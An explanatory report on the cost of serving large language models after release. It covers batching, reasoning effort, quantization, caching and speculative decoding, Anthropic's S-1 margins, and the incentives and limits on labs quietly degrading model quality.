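# Cutting the cost of running AI models after release: what tempts labs to do it, and what law and reputation do to restrain them

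## What does it mean to serve an AI model, and which parts can change after release?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. The companies that build the leading ones, usually known as labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A lab first trains the model on very large collections of writing and code, which sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Running the trained model to produce an answer is called inference. Once the model is on sale, the lab offers inference to customers as a service, which is known as serving the model. A lab trains a model once but pays for inference with every request, so it always has some reason to look for a cheaper way to produce the same answer, or one nearly as good.

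Most customers use a model without having a copy of it. They send requests over the internet to computers that the lab owns or rents, and get text back. The lab can change much of what happens in between without customers noticing. Some labs publish their models' weights, which lets any company with suitable chips host the model and sell access to it. These open-weight models are useful evidence because outsiders can compare one host with another.

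### From prompt to answer

Models process text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Suppose a user pastes in a 6,000-word contract, roughly 8,000 tokens, and asks whether it allows early termination. The lab's software adds standing instructions, called a system prompt, that the user usually does not see. It may also choose which of several models will answer. The request then joins a queue for an accelerator, a chip (usually a GPU) that performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once.

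*GAUSS* (Bharadwaj, Mallick and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report on predicting the speed of such systems, divides the work on the chip into two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes all 8,000 tokens of the prompt in parallel, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast this goes. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it must read the weights from memory again, along with the key-value cache, a stored record of the conversation so far. Much of the chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle while this data arrives.

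Serving one person at a time would therefore be wasteful. Providers group requests from many users into a batch, so that one pass over the weights yields a token for each of them. Bharadwaj and colleagues approximate the time for one such step as

p + q(C/B) + rB

where B is the number of requests in the batch, C is the total length of the conversations it holds, and p, q and r are constants that engineers measure for the particular hardware and software. Each step produces B tokens, so the fixed cost p comes to only p/B per token. A larger batch makes tokens cheaper, while the last term makes each user's answer arrive more slowly. Memory sets the ceiling, because every conversation's cache takes up room that another request could have used.

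Queues add a further limit. In the queueing model that Bharadwaj and colleagues use, the average wait is proportional to λ/(1 − ρ), where λ is the rate at which requests arrive and ρ is the share of capacity in use. Going from 80% to 95% of capacity therefore makes the average wait nearly five times as long. A lab close to full capacity can find more chips, let people wait, or refuse some requests and cap others, which engineers call load shedding. It can also use less computing for each answer. Whether that makes the answer worse depends on how the lab does it.

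### The weights and everything around them

Changing the weights gives a different model. The serving configuration is everything else in the system that affects an answer: the numerical precision at which the chips store the weights, how much of a long conversation the model receives, the system prompt, the routing of requests between models, and the software that connects these parts. It also includes reasoning effort, which is probably the easiest part to understand and one of the easiest to change.

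Current models generally write out intermediate working, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Reasoning effort controls how many tokens go into that working. OpenAI offers developers levels from "none" to "max", though the available levels and the default vary by model. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, by the machine-learning writer Raschka, stresses that raising the effort uses more tokens with the same weights, whereas switching models changes the weights. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the setting is a line of text in the system prompt, and the model has been trained to adjust the length of its working in response. An operator can therefore change the effort for every user of a product by editing one default.

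Figures from the Chinese lab DeepSeek show how much this can matter. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports percentage scores for one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, run in three modes on the same tests.

| Test | No reasoning | High | Max |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| SWE Verified (repairs to real software) | 73.6 | 79.4 | 80.6 |
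| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice knowledge) | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |

DeepSeek's table compares bundles of settings rather than effort alone. On the reasoning and knowledge tests, the modes also had different amounts of working space (8,000, 128,000 and 384,000 tokens), and on mathematics the Max mode got a more demanding prompt. But customers get a bundle too. The table also suggests why a quiet reduction might go unnoticed. Dropping from Max to High lowers the score by about one point on three of the four tests. Turning reasoning off drastically lowers the competition mathematics score but takes less than five points off the multiple-choice score, so a person who mostly asks questions like the multiple-choice ones might never notice.

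Open-weight models provide a second kind of evidence, since several companies host what is nominally the same model. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) tested 19 services offering OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Six had labels such as "Turbo" or "FP8", which indicate that the host stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, a saving known as quantization. Those six averaged 5.5 points lower on a set of mathematics problems than the 13 running at higher precision. The hosts may also have differed in other ways, so precision may not explain the whole gap. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) conclude more generally, from a routing company's records for the last quarter of 2025, that a model's name does not identify what the buyer gets. They define a hosted service by eight components, including the provider, the usable length of conversation, the speed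 and the reliability. They also include the time of measurement, because the same provider's service can drift from one month to the next.

### Three ways of selling access

Individuals mostly subscribe to an app such as ChatGPT or Claude for a flat monthly fee, with usage limits. Their plan determines which models they can use. For example, when OpenAI brought GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT in July 2026, it offered the model on eligible paid plans but not on the free or Go plans. The fee is the same whether a subscriber asks ten questions or a thousand, so the lab keeps any money it saves by using less computing to answer them.

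Software developers pay by the token to use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, and the company's rate table lists output at $50 per million. Hidden reasoning tokens count as output. If the earlier contract question has an 8,000-token prompt, 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token reply, the input costs 8 cents and the output costs 22.5 cents, including 20 cents for reasoning that the customer cannot read.

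How a lab sells access to a model affects how much it gains from cutting costs. If the lab lowers the effort behind an API request, its costs fall, but so does the customer's bill. If it quantizes the model instead, it can use less computing per token and still charge the full price. With a subscription, neither change reduces revenue unless subscribers cancel. API customers also tend to have more control because they can set the effort level themselves, while app users often use the lab's default.

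Large organizations often negotiate enterprise contracts with their own prices, volumes and terms of service. Outsiders seldom see these contracts, and Li and colleagues caution that the list prices they collected may differ from what such customers pay. The contracts may also include promises about quality that the public terms lack.

### What a model name tells the buyer

A snapshot is a version of a model that the provider says it will keep fixed until retirement. Developers want snapshots because they test their products against a particular model and do not want it to change afterward. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, an identifier such as claude-opus-4-8 always refers to the same set of weights, and an updated model gets a new identifier.

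That promise means a customer can be confident about the weights, but Anthropic reserves the right to change the infrastructure that serves them, which includes the request router, the safety classifiers and the software that selects each token. It acknowledges that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Anthropic also promises not to update the "configuration" of an existing identifier, but it doesn't define the word, so it is hard to tell whether the promise covers numerical precision, for example.

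Other model names are designed to point to different models over time. OpenAI maintains one called chat-latest for developers who want the newest chat model, and its *Changelog* records a switch to a newer model on 6 August 2026. OpenAI can also update a product without renaming it, as when it announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API on 28 May 2026. Even a fixed snapshot is eventually withdrawn. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI told developers on 2 June 2026 that it would withdraw several image models on 1 December, giving them six months to switch.

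### Four things that people call nerfing

Users who think a model has become worse often say the lab has "nerfed" it, a video game term for making a weapon weaker. The complaint covers at least four different situations.

One is a deliberate cost cut, in which the lab changes the service to save money or capacity and knows or accepts that answers will be worse. A host can do this openly, as with the "Turbo" labels, but a lab could also do it without telling anyone.

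A product trade-off gives up some quality for something that users themselves may want, usually speed. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its programming tool, Claude Code, from high to medium. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, some users had been waiting so long that the program looked frozen, and in internal tests medium effort was slightly less intelligent but had much shorter delays. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product. Users complained that the tool felt less intelligent, and the company reversed the decision a little over a month later.

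Software faults can also make a model worse without anyone intending it. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, recorded a decline that lasted 56.5 hours in August 2025, after Anthropic released faulty changes to its inference software. A later fault in Claude Code began as an efficiency measure. Anthropic meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but a bug discarded it again on every later turn. The tool became forgetful and repetitive. It probably also became more expensive to run, because each request missed the cache and earlier text had to be reprocessed. Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A decline caused by a cost-saving project therefore does not prove that the lab chose to sell a worse product.

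The fourth possibility is that the service has not changed. A model picks each token partly at random, so identical prompts can yield different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that answers can vary even with the randomness switched off. The main cause is that batch size varies with how many other people are using the system, which changes the order in which the chip adds numbers and therefore how the results are rounded, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. This variation doesn't systematically make answers better or worse, but it looks like decline to someone whose request has just failed. If an unchanged model solves a task four times in five, and a user tries it once on Monday and once on Tuesday, there is about a one in six chance that it will succeed on Monday and fail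 on Tuesday.

A model can appear to get worse at some tasks even after a deliberate increase in effort. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raised GPT-5.6 Sol by one effort level on 89 computer tasks. It solved five tasks that it had failed at the lower level and failed eight that it had solved. They ran each task only once per level, and in a follow-up with four runs, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce. Willison notes that complaints about degraded models often turn out to be unfounded. In the Claude Code case, however, the users were right, and Anthropic at first could neither reproduce the problems nor distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback.

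Which category a change belongs to depends on what the lab knew and why it acted. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words. It wanted to make the tool less wordy, and several weeks of testing had found no harm, but a wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. If the company's account is accurate, this was a product trade-off with a drawback that Anthropic had not foreseen. Shorter answers also save computing, so an outsider who saw only the new instruction could have concluded that the aim was to cut costs. Whether users knew about a change is easier to establish than why the lab made it, so a change counts as silent here if the lab did not tell users beforehand, whatever its reason.

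Sun and colleagues describe reasoning effort as what economists call a credence good, meaning the buyer cannot judge how much was needed even after receiving it. A car owner, similarly, cannot easily tell whether the mechanic had to replace a part. The result of a task doesn't show whether less effort would have been enough to succeed or whether more would have prevented a failure. Sellers of credence goods can profit by delivering less than the buyer supposes, as long as customers stay, contracts allow it and regulators do not step in.

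## What does serving cost, and what does a lab gain by cutting it?

How much a lab can gain by delivering less depends on what an answer costs to produce. The usual unit is the token, and the basic calculation is one division:

cost per token = hourly price of the hardware ÷ tokens produced per hour

For example, a server with eight accelerators that rents for $24 an hour and writes 4,000 tokens a second would produce 14.4 million tokens an hour, at a cost of about $1.67 per million. In practice, rental prices and speeds vary a lot. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the data company PitchBook, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for more than 220,000 chips. That is at most about $7.80 per chip per hour, or $62 for eight, and at the same speed a million tokens would cost about $4.30. Newer chips may write faster, which would lower that figure.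 A rented server costs the same whether or not anyone is using it, so a lab that keeps its servers busy only half the time pays twice as much per token.

A lab can save by paying less for hardware, by getting more tokens per hour from the same hardware (for example, through quantization), or by generating fewer tokens per answer (for example, by lowering reasoning effort).

### Reading, writing and batching

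A prompt token costs less to process than an answer token, because the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for every token it writes. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) attributes the cost of answer tokens to this dependence on memory, since the fast memory that models need is scarce. Anthropic charges five times as much for answer tokens as for prompt tokens on both models listed in Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a company that researches private firms. A million prompt tokens cost $4 with Opus 5.5 and $10 with Fable 5.1, while a million answer tokens cost $20 and $50.

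To see how much batching saves, suppose that every step takes 20 milliseconds to read the weights, plus 0.05 milliseconds for each request in the batch. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the time needed to read stored conversations. For the same $24 server, they give:

| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second, whole server | Tokens per second, each user | Cost per million tokens |
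|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | $134 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 40 | $1.67 |
| 400 | 10,000 | 25 | $0.67 |

Processing a hundred requests together instead of one makes tokens 80 times cheaper and slows each user's text by only a fifth. Raising the batch from a hundred to four hundred saves another dollar per million tokens, but text then reaches users more than a third more slowly. A busy lab already has the easy savings from batching, and further savings would make its users wait longer.

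Customers cannot infer any of this from the price. PitchBook points out that a lower price may reflect better hardware and fuller servers, or it may be a subsidy.

### Anthropic's margin

Outsiders had to guess at the real costs until Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October 2026. A company files an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) note in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the filing's annual accounts are audited but the 2026 results are not.

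*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and that its cost of revenue for the tokens it served to customers was $2.4 billion. Serving therefore cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. That left a gross margin, the share of revenue remaining after the direct cost of delivering a service, of about 85%, the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If every token earned the same margin, which is unlikely, a million output tokens from Opus 5.5 would cost about $3 to produce. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic does not disclose how many tokens it processes or what they cost, so outsiders cannot check this estimate.

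Earlier estimates were far lower. In June, Rolfes put the gross margin at about 29% for the first quarter and 44% for the second. Rolfes subtracted Anthropic's computing cost per dollar of revenue (71 cents, then a projected 56 cents) and treated the rest as gross profit. But that computing also includes research and the training of future models, which accountants do not count as a cost of delivering the current one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the company-wide total for the half-year, and subtracting it from revenue leaves 45%. Rolfes's figures are therefore roughly right as the share of revenue left after all computing, but they are not gross margins.

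Rolfes also guessed that high-volume API customers might yield a margin of only 15% to 25%, and that guess has held up less well. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use. If they all yielded 25%, the company's overall margin could not exceed 40%, even if subscribers cost nothing to serve. Its margin is higher than that, so either serving is much cheaper than Rolfes thought or Anthropic books much of its cost outside cost of revenue.

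Kahn's figure for research spending also needs correcting. It puts "computing and infrastructure costs" for the research and development of future models at $9.7 billion, but the whole company spent only $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure. The $9.7 billion is probably the entire research and development budget, including salaries. Subtracting the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers from the computing total leaves at least $6.5 billion for all other computing, nearly three times as much.

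Kahn also repeats Anthropic's statement that it makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar spent on computing. According to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, this describes only the second quarter, when revenue was $11.6 billion and computing cost $5.6 billion, a ratio of 2.08. The ratio for the whole first half was 1.82, which implies about 1.40 for the first quarter. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, reports that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Sacra calculates that revenue per dollar of computing fell back to $1.72 in the third quarter.

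Two accounting choices affect how far to trust the 85%. The first is how a company books the computing used by free users. It can count that computing as a cost of revenue or as a marketing expense, on the theory that some of those users will later pay. Kahn describes the $2.4 billion as the cost of tokens served to customers, so it is unclear whether the figure includes people on Claude's free plan. If Anthropic books free use elsewhere, moving it into cost of revenue would lower the margin by about six points for every $1 billion moved.

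The second is the share that cloud companies keep when they resell Claude. Strauss and O'Reilly report that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each company. Rolfes wrote that Anthropic counts everything the final customer pays as revenue, so the clouds' share must be among its expenses. If that share were 20%, for example, it would have come to about $1.3 billion in the half-year. If the $2.4 billion included that amount, only $1.1 billion would be left for the computing itself. It therefore seems more likely that Anthropic books most of these fees elsewhere, perhaps as a selling expense, though the published totals are not detailed enough to confirm this. The fees add less to the temptation to cut corners, because they presumably depend on what the customer pays and would not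 fall if Anthropic used less computing per answer.

A high margin weakens the temptation to cut serving costs. A 10% cut would have saved Anthropic $240 million over the half-year, or 1.5% of revenue. If the cut had driven away customers who brought in more than about 1.7% of revenue, Anthropic would have lost money on it.

### OpenAI and DeepSeek

OpenAI's reported figures are less detailed. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, summarizes OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 in costs per dollar of revenue. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. These totals combine serving with training and everything else, so they don't give a gross margin to compare with Anthropic's 85%.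 The comparison also depends on the year, since Sacra's figures show that Anthropic spent $1.72 on computing alone per dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025.

In early March 2025, DeepSeek published figures closer to an actual cost per token. They covered 24 hours of serving its V3 and R1 models on an average of about 227 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, for a total of $87,072 that day. A server reading prompts handled about 73,700 tokens a second, and one writing answers produced about 14,800. Dividing the $16 hourly rental for a server by those speeds gives about 6 cents per million tokens read and 30 cents per million written. The first figure understates the cost of reading uncached prompts, because more than half of the prompt tokens were already in a cache.

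DeepSeek calculated that it would have earned $562,027 that day if it had charged R1's full price for every token, which implies a margin of about 85%. The match with Anthropic is a coincidence. DeepSeek said that its real revenue was much lower, because its app and website were free, V3 was cheaper than R1 and it gave discounts at night. The figures are old, but they show that the gap between a token's list price and its computing cost was already large then.

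### When chips are scarce

In the short run, a lab that uses less computing may not lower its bill. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, who compare it to an airline that has leased its planes and must pay whether or not the seats are full. Tully reports that 70% of Anthropic's large infrastructure deals, by value, are non-cancellable. If Anthropic halves the computing behind each answer on a quiet night, it still owes nearly the same amount for capacity.

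The gain then depends on how the lab uses the freed capacity. Suppose a change doubles the output of the $24-an-hour server, which had been producing 14.4 million tokens an hour. If the lab can hand back the servers it no longer needs, the work that used to take one server an hour costs $12 less. If it can't hand them back and has no other use for them, it saves almost nothing. If customers are waiting to buy more tokens at $20 per million, the same server brings in another $288 an hour. Economists call this the opportunity cost of the capacity, meaning the value of the best thing the lab could have done with it instead.

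That best use may be research. Labs train models on the same kinds of chips that they use to serve them, and most of Anthropic's computing already goes to something other than serving paying customers. A lab in a hurry to finish its next model might accept slightly worse answers from the current one in order to train sooner, even if doing so saved little money. The lab could move some of the freed chips to training, but not all of them, because serving and training don't always suit the same machines.

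Recent prices suggest that spare capacity has been valuable. Anthropic describes the market for computing as "intensely competitive" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Its main suppliers also build their own AI products, and the company warns that they could put their own needs first. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity that "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). When a lab is renting extra capacity at such prices, each chip it frees is worth at least the price of the rental it replaces.

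When computing capacity is scarce, a lab also loses less by annoying customers, because others are waiting to replace those who leave, at least for a while. The temptation to use less computing per answer should therefore be strongest when demand exceeds supply. A lab with spare capacity cannot quickly replace the revenue from customers who leave, so it has little reason to make its answers worse. Outsiders cannot easily tell which situation a lab is in. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic does not say how much of its contracted capacity has arrived or is in use.

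### Who pays for the tokens

When customers pay a flat subscription, the lab keeps whatever it saves, and it can save the most on its heaviest users. Claude Pro costs $20 a month. If output cost $7.50 per million tokens to produce, a Pro subscriber who used more than about 2.7 million output tokens in a month would cost the lab more than the fee. The lab could reduce that cost with shorter reasoning, a cheaper model or tighter usage limits. The incentive to cut costs is stronger with free users because they pay nothing, although advertising can bring in some revenue. OpenAI has begun testing ads in ChatGPT's free and Go plans.

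Billing by the token works differently. The table below uses Fable 5.1's price of $50 per million output tokens and assumes that serving costs 15% of the price, Anthropic's average share. The request is the earlier question about a contract, with 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token reply. The table leaves out the prompt, and all three cases are hypothetical.

| | Output tokens | Customer pays | Serving costs | Lab keeps |
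|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal service | 4,500 | 22.5¢ | 3.4¢ | 19.1¢ |
| Half the reasoning | 2,500 | 12.5¢ | 1.9¢ | 10.6¢ |
| A model that costs half as much to run, same price | 4,500 | 22.5¢ | 1.7¢ | 20.8¢ |

When a customer pays by the token, halving the reasoning saves the lab 1.5 cents but loses it 10 cents of revenue. With a subscriber, the lab saves the same 1.5 cents and loses no revenue. If chips are scarce, the lab can recover the 10 cents by selling the freed chip time to someone else, but it still sells only the same number of tokens in total. Running a cheaper model at the old price raises profit under both kinds of billing, and raises it more when chips are scarce, because the lab can serve twice as many full-price tokens with the same hardware.

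Kahn reports that about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's first-half revenue, roughly 80%, came from enterprise customers who pay by consumption. For most of its business, then, quietly reducing how much its models reason would usually cut its sales. Anthropic's incentive is less clear with customers who have committed to a minimum spend. Kahn notes that it has been moving enterprises toward multi-year deals that offer cheaper tokens in return for such a commitment. Until a customer reaches the minimum, extra tokens bring in no extra money, so the contract works much like a subscription.

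Labs sometimes choose to earn less per task. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that customers pay 40% less to complete a task with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, so they would have to run two thirds more tasks for Anthropic's revenue to stay level. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but total revenue rose by more than $5 billion because customers used so much more. A lab can advertise a cheaper model and hope for that kind of growth, which it can hardly do with a reduction in effort that it wants to keep quiet.

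A customer who pays by the token can see the number of output tokens fall when the lab shortens the reasoning, even if the reasoning itself is hidden. But the bill does not change if the lab substitutes a cheaper model that writes the same number of tokens.

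## Which savings leave the answers unchanged, and which do not?

A lab that is short of chips or money can respond in three ways. Exact savings carry out the same calculation with less waste, so the probability of each word stays the same apart from small rounding differences. Lossy savings replace the calculation with one that is cheaper to run, which can change the answers. Rationing leaves the answers unchanged but reduces how many the lab serves. A lab can be open or secretive about any of the three.

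### Exact savings

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and a lab can shorten the wait without changing the model by improving the kernels, the small programs that carry out the model's arithmetic on the chip. A better kernel computes the same result but moves less data or keeps more of the chip busy. According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the company's production kernels, and this and related kernel work cut end-to-end serving costs by 20%. At Anthropic's ratio of serving cost to revenue, a cut of that size would save about three cents per dollar of revenue. The only change users might notice is faster text. A faulty kernel could still change answers, so OpenAI checks the new kernels with a verification tool.

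Prompt caching avoids processing the same text twice. When a new request begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, the server reuses the key-value cache it computed for that part. This matters most for agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps and receives the whole history again at each step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each of 29 further steps. The chips would process about 1.17 million prompt tokens without caching and 68,000 with it.

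The saving in money is smaller, because the model still has to write its answers and read the cache. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites an evaluation in which caching cut the cost of long agent tasks by 41% to 80% and made the first token arrive 13% to 31% sooner. OpenAI's agent software adds new material only at the end of the history, because a change near the beginning would make the cache useless for everything after it.

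Speculative decoding speeds up the writing. In the method that Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, describe, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. That pass takes hardly longer than writing a single token, since most of the time goes on reading the weights. Suppose the draft model has picked a token to which it gave probability q, and the large model gives the same token probability p. The server accepts the token with probability

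min(1, p/q)

If the larger model rejects a guessed token, it also discards the guesses that follow. It then draws a replacement from the tokens to which it gives a higher probability (p) than the draft model does (q), in proportion to p − q.

This rule reproduces the large model's probabilities exactly. For example, the large model might write "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, while the draft model writes "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%. The server accepts every "no" (20% of cases) and three quarters of the "yes" guesses (60% of cases). In the remaining 20%, it replaces "yes" with "no", which brings "no" up to 40%.

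If the server accepts each guess with probability a, independently of the others, and the draft model makes k guesses at a time, one pass of the large model produces on average

(1 − a^(k+1))/(1 − a)

tokens. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, that is about 3.4 tokens instead of one. Drafting takes time too. If each guess takes a twentieth as long as a pass of the large model, the overall speedup is about 2.8 times. Leviathan and colleagues measured speedups of two to three times on a model with 11 billion parameters (another word for weights).

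Speculative decoding speeds up busy servers less, because checking wrong guesses wastes arithmetic. That waste causes little delay while the chip is waiting for memory, but more when a large batch already keeps it busy. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-weight models, found that a variant of the method made a model with 7 billion parameters run about 2.2 times as fast with one request at a time, and 1.5 times as fast with 64. OpenAI reports that a better draft model improved the efficiency of its token generation by more than 15%.

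Users see text arrive faster, though the speedup varies with how often the two models agree. The guarantee that answers stay unchanged depends on the server following the acceptance rule. A lab that accepted more guesses than the rule allows would save more, but its answers would become more like the small model's.

Even exact savings change some answers in practice, because of rounding. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, tested a small model on 3,380 mathematics, knowledge and programming questions under seven supposedly exact settings, including caching and three kinds of speculative decoding. Compared with the standard setup, each setting changed whether the answer was right on 1.5% to 1.8% of questions. Sending the questions in a different order changed about 1.7%, so the savings added no measurable variation beyond what users already get. Accuracy moved by less than half a percentage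 point. When Rane switched to kernels whose rounding does not depend on the batch, all seven settings reproduced the original text exactly.

Small differences can grow larger in longer tasks. *Same Request, Different Answer* reports that caching changed the output in 37% of multi-step tasks with 16-bit weights and in 82.5% with 4-bit weights. In a separate test on school mathematics, some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy. Bugs can do more harm than rounding. The same paper cites a report to the developers of vLLM, a widely used serving program, that accuracy fell from about 78% to 60% when caching interacted with another part of the software.

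### Storing the numbers with fewer bits

Quantization, which stores a model's parameters, or weights, in fewer bits, has more published evidence than any other saving that can change the answers. A model with 400 billion parameters needs 800 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, 400 GB at 8 bits and 200 GB at 4 bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the software typically divides the weights into small groups, gives each group its own scale and rounds each weight to the nearest available value.

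Weights stored in fewer bits take less time to read and leave more memory for users' conversations. They may also fit on fewer chips. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) notes that Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, needs at least two 80 GB chips at 16 bits but only one at 4 bits. Recent chips also calculate faster with numbers that use fewer bits. *ReSET* (2026) reports that Nvidia's B200 chip has about four times the throughput in 4-bit arithmetic that it has in 16-bit.

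At 8 bits, the loss of accuracy is often too small to measure. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* summarizes more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models. One 8-bit format caused no measurable loss, another caused a loss of 1% to 3%, and 4-bit weights often did about as well as 8-bit ones. The loss also depends on the model's size. The table gives average scores from *K2-Horizon* on seven tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and following instructions.

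| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 375 billion | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.2 |
| 7 billion | 79.4 | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| 3.7 billion | 73.2 | 71.4 | 66.3 |
| 0.9 billion | 58.8 | 57.9 | 53.5 |

The largest model used different 8-bit and 4-bit formats from the other three, so size may not explain the whole pattern. But the leading labs' flagship models are probably closer to the top row than the bottom one.

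These tests are short, so they can miss losses that appear on longer tasks. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five models on reading documents of up to 128,000 tokens and on writing long texts. Accuracy fell by less than 1% on average with the 8-bit methods, and by 1.8%, 2.7% and 6.9% with the three 4-bit methods. On one test of finding facts in long documents, the worst of these methods reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 59%, while a Qwen model of nearly the same size did slightly better than before. Losses also tended to be larger in languages other than English. A lab that checked only short English questions could easily approve a version that fails on long documents in other languages.

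Quantization can also make a model much worse at agent tasks while barely changing its mathematics scores. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) discusses a 3-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B that scored 96.9% on competition mathematics, against 97.7% for the original. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks that take an agent about 150 tool calls each, it solved only 63% as many tasks as the original. Kim made another 3-bit version that avoided this loss, using recordings of agents at work to decide where precision mattered. It solved 47 of the 113 tasks, against 44 for the original, a difference within the noise. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) similarly describes only marginal losses in the final quantized versions of the Laguna models but significant losses in some earlier attempts.

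How carefully a host quantizes a model therefore matters about as much as the number of bits. Gao, Wang and Yu found a 5.5-point gap between hosts of gpt-oss-120B. That is large for a model of its size, which suggests that some hosts quantized it carelessly or differed in other ways.

Individual answers can also change while the average stays the same. Rane found that 3.4% of answers switched between right and wrong with 8-bit weights, about twice as many as with exact savings. Storing the key-value cache at 8 bits had nearly the same effect. In one comparison, 63 wrong answers became right and 61 right answers became wrong. The average user loses nothing, but a developer who has tested a product on particular prompts may find that some no longer work.

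On Rane's single graphics card, 8-bit weights made the model run 1.9 times as fast, compared with 1.23 times for prompt caching and 1.09 times for the best-known kind of speculative decoding tested. The card had little memory, which favours quantization, so a large server would probably show a smaller gap. Even so, a lab that already uses the exact savings has an obvious reason to try quantization next. A lab may have tested and launched its model at low precision, so low precision is not in itself a downgrade. Customers have more reason to worry about a switch after release, when they would probably notice little except faster text.

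### Less reasoning, shorter answers and less context

Lowering reasoning effort saves computing roughly in proportion to the tokens that the model no longer writes. How much it costs in quality depends heavily on the task. The comparison tables in *K2-Horizon* include OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at two effort levels:

| Test | Max effort | Medium effort |
|---|---:|---:|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.9 | 53.2 |
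| CritPt (research physics) | 20.6 | 4.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 39.5 | 25.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.1 | 85.9 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual recall, accuracy) | 42.7 | 40.7 |

At medium effort, Luna lost 28 points on command-line tasks and two points on factual recall. The largest K2-Horizon model lost only half a point when quantized to 4 bits. The models and tests differ, but lowering effort too far can probably do much more damage than careful quantization. DeepSeek's scores at its two highest effort levels suggest that a small reduction may be nearly harmless.

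When a lab lowers a model's default effort, users may notice quicker replies and, on hard problems, more mistakes. If the product has an effort setting, they can raise it again, but many won't. When Anthropic lowered the default in Claude Code, it added notices and a selector to show users they could raise it, but found that most kept the lower default. The choice of default therefore largely determines what the lab spends.

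A model trained to get more done per token can cost less and answer just as well, so a drop in the number of tokens does not prove that a lab has cut effort. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 this way, to take a more direct path through a task.

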